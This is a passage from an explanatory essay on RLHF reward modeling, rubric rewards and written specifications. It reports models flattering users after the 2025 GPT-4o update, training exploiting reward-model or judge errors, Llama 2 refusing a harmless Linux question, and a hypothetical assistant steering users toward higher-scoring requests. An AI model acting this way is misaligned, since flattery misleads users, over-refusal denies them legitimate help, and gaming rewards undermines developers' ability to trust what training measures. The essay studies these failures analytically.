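The ratio helps find pairs whose labels would mistrain a reward model, but it doesn't measure whether the criterion is complete. Both judges are the same language model, so they may share biases. The method keeps a pair only if the reply that meets the criterion also has the higher overall score. This excludes every case where the criterion should override general quality, and UltraRM failed badly on such cases.

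The critic is right that no description of a context is complete, but a comparison needs only enough detail that further facts would seldom change which reply is better. Spotting an arithmetic error requires no added context, and comparing the two sky replies may require only the reader's age and purpose. Developers can estimate how often further facts reverse a choice and add detail where reversals are common. But they can test only the facts they think of, and the labelers who help them may overlook the others too.

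## Aligning a model to an explicit objective

An explicit objective is a written statement of what a model's replies should achieve. For example, the developers of a reading app might write that a six-year-old must be able to follow every answer and that everything in it must be true. This objective doesn't describe the whole context, but people can grade replies against it. Suppose the developers then take a shortcut and train the app's model on scores from a ready-made reward model, which learned from context-free labels.

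During training, the average score rises by 2 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labelers like the original ones would choose a reply that scores 2 points higher about 88% of the time, provided the reward model still predicts their choices on the new replies. This percentage doesn't measure whether replies suit six-year-olds or are true. The rise is evidence that the app meets its objective only if someone has checked that higher-scoring replies are easier for children and no less accurate. To check this, the developers must grade replies against the objective, which they had hoped to avoid.

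Suppose developers want a model to answer children's questions in simple words, but they grade its answers and find that 30% use words like "wavelength". They can't tell from this result what to fix. Labelers may have preferred technical answers, or they may have preferred simple ones while the reward model learned something else. The language model may have learned to produce replies that the reward model overrates. The objective itself may also be wrong, if children enjoy a few hard words.

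If the developers had asked labelers to choose the reply that a six-year-old could follow, they could regrade a few hundred labels to see whether the labelers had done so. They can't check context-free labels this way. A labeler who chose the "wavelength" reply for an imagined physics student made no mistake, and a reward model isn't faulty for reproducing that choice.

### Objective mismatch

Developers use a different measure at each stage of RLHF. They judge the reward model by its accuracy on held-out labels, the language model's training by the average reward score, and the finished model by benchmarks and user tests. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, a 2023 position paper, Lambert and Calandra point out that developers assume these measures improve together, although nobody has proved it. They call this problem objective mismatch, a term from a branch of reinforcement learning in which a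 system learns to predict its surroundings and then uses the predictions to act. In that setting, the most accurate predictions don't always lead to the best actions.

Reward models typically reach at most 60% to 75% accuracy on held-out labels. A flaw that barely changes this accuracy can still have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose 1% of a model's replies open with a compliment to the user, and the reward model scores those replies one point too high. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such reply, so the flaw can lower held-out accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. But with the penalty weight β at 0.1, the exact solution to the training objective multiplies the odds of a compliment by exp(10), or about 22,000. If the replies otherwise score the same, more than 99% of the trained model's replies will open with a compliment.

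A less accurate reward model can also be the better one to train on. Its extra errors do no harm if they all fall on pairs of equally good replies, because it doesn't matter which of the two replies training favors.

Lambert and Calandra's examples include Llama 2's chat model, which refused to answer "How do I kill a Linux process", a harmless question about stopping a computer program. They think reward models overvalue some phrases that don't benefit users, such as safety warnings, and that chat models learn to use these phrases in training. Examples like these show that mismatch happens but not how often. Lambert and Calandra recommend studying it by changing one part of the process at a time, for instance by comparing reward models under a fixed set of evaluations.

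If labelers dislike the unwanted compliments, developers could find them by collecting new labels on the trained model's replies. If labelers like the compliments, the scores predict their choices well, and the developers wanted something other than what labelers choose.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the update moved the model further from the company's stated objective.

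OpenAI has given two accounts of what caused GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also said that OpenAI used signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to teach models how to apply the principles in its Model Spec. However, a click doesn't record which standard the user applied.

The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives user feedback a smaller role. The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the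 shift toward sycophancy because it can favor agreeable replies.

An invented example shows how adding a signal can have this effect even if the original signal stays the same.

| Reply | Primary score | Approval score | Total at 80% and 20% | Total at 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Flattering | 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.25 |

The episode is limited evidence against pairwise labels, because a thumbs-up rates a single reply rather than comparing two. OpenAI also doesn't say what its primary signal consisted of, and it may have included a reward model trained on pairwise labels. If so, those labels were helping to prevent the flattery.

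However, OpenAI does use side-by-side choices as one of its measures when it tries out a new model on a small number of users. Those users seemed to like the update, and most of OpenAI's other evaluations looked good too, but none of those evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, began withdrawing it on April 28, and later called the release the wrong decision.

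This is the reading app's problem on a much larger scale. Users' approval didn't show that the model met the Spec, and even OpenAI could explain the failure only tentatively, as the combined effect of several changes. Its remedy included new tests for sycophancy, which it could write because it had stated that it didn't want sycophancy.

### Standards for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a general assistant should meet standards suited to its role, much as people expect a doctor to act as a good doctor would, rather than target anyone's preferences. On this view, OpenAI would still have had the wrong target if it had tried to predict long-term satisfaction better.

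A single score can be reasonable for a narrow task. Someone buying groceries can usually trade quality against price, and someone checking math homework can weigh correctness against length. A badly learned score also does limited damage if the system works only on that task. But people may have no settled way to compare, say, a career abroad with staying near their parents. A single scale for every request a general assistant gets therefore includes comparisons that people have never made.

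A critic could object that the score ranks replies rather than careers, so the highest-scoring reply might be one that explains both options well and leaves the decision to the user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want something close to this. In their view, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user values, doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice, and respects other people's interests as well as the user's. They suggest training assistants on human judgments about such behavior. The training could still use pairwise labels, but labelers would answer "Which reply would a good assistant give?" instead of "Which reply do you prefer?"

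Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think existing RLHF already works somewhat like this, because labelers judge replies by criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They conclude that the labels are evidence about those standards more than about anyone's preferences. This conclusion fits projects that give labelers detailed instructions better than projects that only name a quality, because a labeler who has to decide what "helpful" means is partly setting the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose what kind of target to use but leave the content of a good assistant's standards to society.

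### A reason to steer the user

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider reward models that receive the context along with the reply. They call these an intermediate solution, possibly adequate for systems with a limited scope. In a system that operates across many contexts, they see a new risk. If such a system maximizes its total reward over time, it pursues

total reward = score in context 1 + score in context 2 + score in context 3 + ...

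The system can raise this total by improving its replies or by influencing which contexts come up. Suppose an assistant usually scores 9 when a user asks for a joke and 5 when the user asks for help with taxes. The assistant would then have an incentive to steer the user toward jokes.

Pairwise labels make this worse because they don't determine how scores for different prompts compare. The 4-point advantage of jokes could be an accident of training, and then the assistant would be steering users toward requests that aren't even easier to satisfy.

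Standard RLHF creates little incentive of this kind, because it treats each reply as a complete task and the model can't increase its reward by influencing the next request. The risk arises when developers reward a model for whole conversations or for long periods of work as an agent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing systems that have preferences within each sequence of contexts but none between different sequences. Such a system would try to answer a tax question well, but would have no preference between being asked about taxes and being asked for a joke. They admit it's unclear how to build such systems at scale.

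### Turning an objective into a reward

Developers who want to train on an explicit objective need to convert it into numbers, and they can do this by training a separate reward model for each quality they care about. *LexReward* (2026) describes three reward models for Chinese legal text, which score qualities it calls element, style and chain. All three use the Bradley-Terry loss, but the pairs come from grading replies against a rubric for each quality. Developers can therefore use pairwise comparisons to train on an explicit objective, as long as the choices follow from a stated standard. Separate scores also show which quality a reply lacks, which a developer can't learn from a reward model that merges labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

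A rubric is a list of criteria that a person or a language model checks one by one. The usual score is a weighted sum:

score = sum over criteria of (weight × 1 if the reply meets the criterion, or 0 if it doesn't)

The reading app's developers might use the rubric below, applied here to a flashlight reply with a mistake and to a long technical reply.

| Criterion | Weight | Simple reply with a mistake | Accurate technical reply |
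|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in it is true | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A six-year-old can follow it | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| It has fewer than 100 words | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Score | | 5 | 5 |

Both replies score 5, and neither suits the app. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) describe this general weakness of adding up points in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*: different patterns of met and unmet criteria can earn the same reward. They instead use a statistical model from educational testing, which treats the pattern of met criteria as evidence about one underlying quality, much as a pattern of right answers is evidence about a student's ability. This raised the average share of criteria met by a 4-billion-parameter language model by 1.7 percentage points compared with a standard training method.

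That approach assumes that all the criteria measure the same underlying quality. It suits a rubric where better replies tend to meet every criterion, but works poorly when criteria conflict, as scientific detail and simplicity do. The app's developers could fix their rubric more simply by rejecting every reply that contains a false statement, however well it meets the other criteria.

Choosing the criteria is also difficult. Language models often write the rubrics, and *CDRRM* (2026) reports that earlier methods tend to produce coarse, overlapping criteria. A rubric that lists both "uses simple words" and "is easy to follow" counts nearly the same quality twice, which gives simplicity more weight than anyone intended. People can spot this double counting by reading the rubric, whereas finding the implicit weights in a reward model trained on context-free labels takes experiments.

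Developers can add up the points or have a language model read the whole rubric and give one overall score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares the explicit sum with this implicit method. The implicit method can handle exceptions, but developers no longer control how much each criterion counts.

A written specification covers far more than a rubric for one prompt. People or language models have to judge replies against the specification to produce a score. In 2025, OpenAI said it considers agreement with the Model Spec when choosing reward signals, along with correctness, safety and whether users like the replies.

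### How rubric rewards compare

Rubrics make it clearer what a score is meant to measure, but they don't guarantee better models. *Rubrics as Rewards* found that training on rubrics clearly outperformed training on a language model's numerical ratings. This shows that breaking a judgment into criteria helps an AI judge, but not how rubrics compare with reward models trained on people's choices.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a rubric-based reward model and compares its rankings of the same replies with those of several preference-trained reward models. In the experiments with Gemma and Qwen, the rubric-based model agreed with the preference-trained models about as closely as they agreed with one another. Agreement was lower for GPT-OSS, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.45, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

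The paper warns against treating high agreement with preference-trained models as success, since those models can reward sycophancy. A rubric written to penalize flattery should rank flattering replies lower than they do. The correlations show only that the rubric produces plausible rankings, and developers have to judge the trained model's behavior separately.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared how well a weighted rubric and ready-made reward models predict which replies users choose. Participants chose between two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. On 291 pairs with a strong preference, the rubric predicted the choice 72.8% of the time, while the reward models, given the same personal details, averaged 58.8%.

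This difference is large, but the rubric had an advantage. A language model derived its 12 criteria from other participants' choices in the same study, and a statistical fit to those choices set the weights. The ready-made models weren't trained on those choices. The rubric's score is also still a forecast of choices, even though its criteria are readable. Nobody had decided that replies ought to meet those criteria, so, unlike the reading app's rubric, it doesn't grade replies against an objective.

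Objective mismatch can also occur with a rubric. *Autorubric* (2026) reports training a small language model on 402 prompts, split between training and testing, with about seven expert-checked criteria each. The average rubric score in training rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. On 81 test prompts, the number of replies that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, and the average reply became a third shorter. The shortening is encouraging because preference-trained reward models often favor longer replies. But another language model judged whether each reply met the criteria, and training can exploit that judge's mistakes, as it can with any reward model. *Autorubric* describes rubric rewards as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable.

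### How clear written objectives are

Replacing labels with a written objective may only move the ambiguity into the text. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the practice of stating values as plain text and relying on a language model to interpret them. In the paper's example, a student asks an assistant for the answers to a take-home exam. The instruction "be helpful to users" could justify giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the concepts without answering.

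Edelman and colleagues argue that the effects of patching an objective, for instance by adding a sentence about exams, are hard to predict. Adding "but be safe" after an accident might lead a model to refuse all medical questions. An explicit objective also doesn't fully solve the problem of tracing failures, because when a model does something harmful, its developers can't easily tell whether it misread "helpful", misread "safe" or combined them badly.

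Edelman and colleagues are equally critical of preferences, which don't record anyone's reasons. They want AI systems to represent values in a more structured form that includes how values relate to each other and what justifies them, but concede this work is still mostly theoretical. They exempt law from their criticism because it has precedents and procedures for interpretation. Developers could imitate this by recording how they settled each difficult case, so that later graders follow the same decisions.

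An explicit objective can give a model detailed rules or leave more to its judgment. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. It wants models to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and show care. The update drops most of the old style rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Ordinary preference labels leave out much of this context.

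Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the five values often conflict. In one of the Spec's passages, a user wants to send an angry email they may regret. Faithfulness is a reason to help with the email, while care might be a reason to hold back. The Spec resolves this by having the model mention the possible regret and leave the decision to the user. However, Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases.

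Detail matters a lot to human graders too. In the hate speech study by Röttger and colleagues, labelers agreed closely only when they had detailed guidelines. In Jin and colleagues' benchmark, even criteria written for a single comparison sometimes led to conflicting labels. Graders would probably disagree much more if they had only a list of five values, so most of the Spec's usefulness as a grading standard must come from its details and examples.

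A written specification also doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. OpenAI found in its own evaluations that later GPT-5 models complied with the Spec at rates in the mid-to-high 80s. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version. People can measure these shortfalls only because the standard is written down. No comparable compliance rate exists for "what labelers would have preferred", since nobody knows which user or purpose the labelers had in mind.

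### Whether a named score matches its name

Scores for individual qualities also need checking, because a reward model's "helpfulness" score may not measure helpfulness. An informal forum audit tested ArmoRM, an open reward model that combines 19 named scores into one, by checking whether each score was higher for the reply that people had chosen. Only one of the 19 scores passed on 800 pairs from Anthropic's data, compared with 17 and 18 on two other datasets.

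A score had to agree with people's choices at least 65% of the time to pass, so some that failed were still better than chance. Labelers also chose the more helpful reply in some of the Anthropic pairs and the less harmful one in others. When a user asked for something dangerous, labelers often rejected the more helpful reply, so even a perfect measure of helpfulness would do badly on such pairs.

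The verbosity score shows the problem with the test more clearly. It agreed with only 39% of the choices in Anthropic's data, but people don't always choose the wordier reply, so even a perfect measure of wordiness could have the same result. When the audit used pairs that people had rated as differing mainly in verbosity, the score identified the wordier reply 95% of the time.

The helpfulness score improved less, to 67%, on pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness. Four other scores did better on those pairs. ArmoRM's named scores therefore seem to overlap, and a developer who increased the weight of one might unintentionally reward another quality. One informal audit can't establish how common this is, but developers can use the same method to test each named score on pairs that people have judged for that quality and that are nearly equal in the others.

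### Where context-free labels still help

Context-free labels work well when one reply is clearly better for almost any user and purpose. Labelers can reject a garbled reply, or one that gives 17 times 24 as 418, without knowing who asked. Strong preferences also seem to be more stable. In a small study reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They chose the same reply in 34 of 46 cases where their first preference had been strong, compared with 17 of 29 where it had been slight.

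The labels are also useful for qualities that people recognize but can't define. Many people could pick the funnier of two poems, but few could write a rubric that separates funny poems from dull ones. A rubric would probably reward things that are easy to list, such as rhymes and jokes, and miss whether the poem is funny. Labelers' tastes still differ, so the resulting score describes what is popular with them. Developers can easily make the score more definite by at least naming the quality and the audience.

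People's unexplained choices can also show that a written objective is wrong, even one that seems sensible, such as having an assistant use what it knows about the user. When models in the memory study received ordinary instructions to use personal details where appropriate, participants preferred the personalized reply in 38.7% of comparisons and the other reply in 41.9%. When the instructions encouraged personalization wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. Automatic judges chose the personalized reply much more often than the participants did, so a developer who had put "uses personal details" in a rubric and relied on such judges might never have noticed the problem.

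The participants in that study judged replies to their own questions, so they knew the context without having to state it. Hired labelers who imagine a user are less able to correct an objective in this way. OpenAI's expert testers had a different advantage, since they knew what the Model Spec was meant to achieve. Their vague feeling that something was off was a better guide to whether the update followed the Spec than the approval of the users who tried it.

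Developers can use both kinds of evidence without merging them into one score. *LexReward* notes that rubrics often give the same score to replies of different quality, so labelers can still choose between them. The reading app's developers could first reject every answer that is false or too hard for a six-year-old, then use a reward model trained on general preferences to choose among the rest. A livelier answer would still beat a duller one, but liveliness could no longer make up for a false statement.
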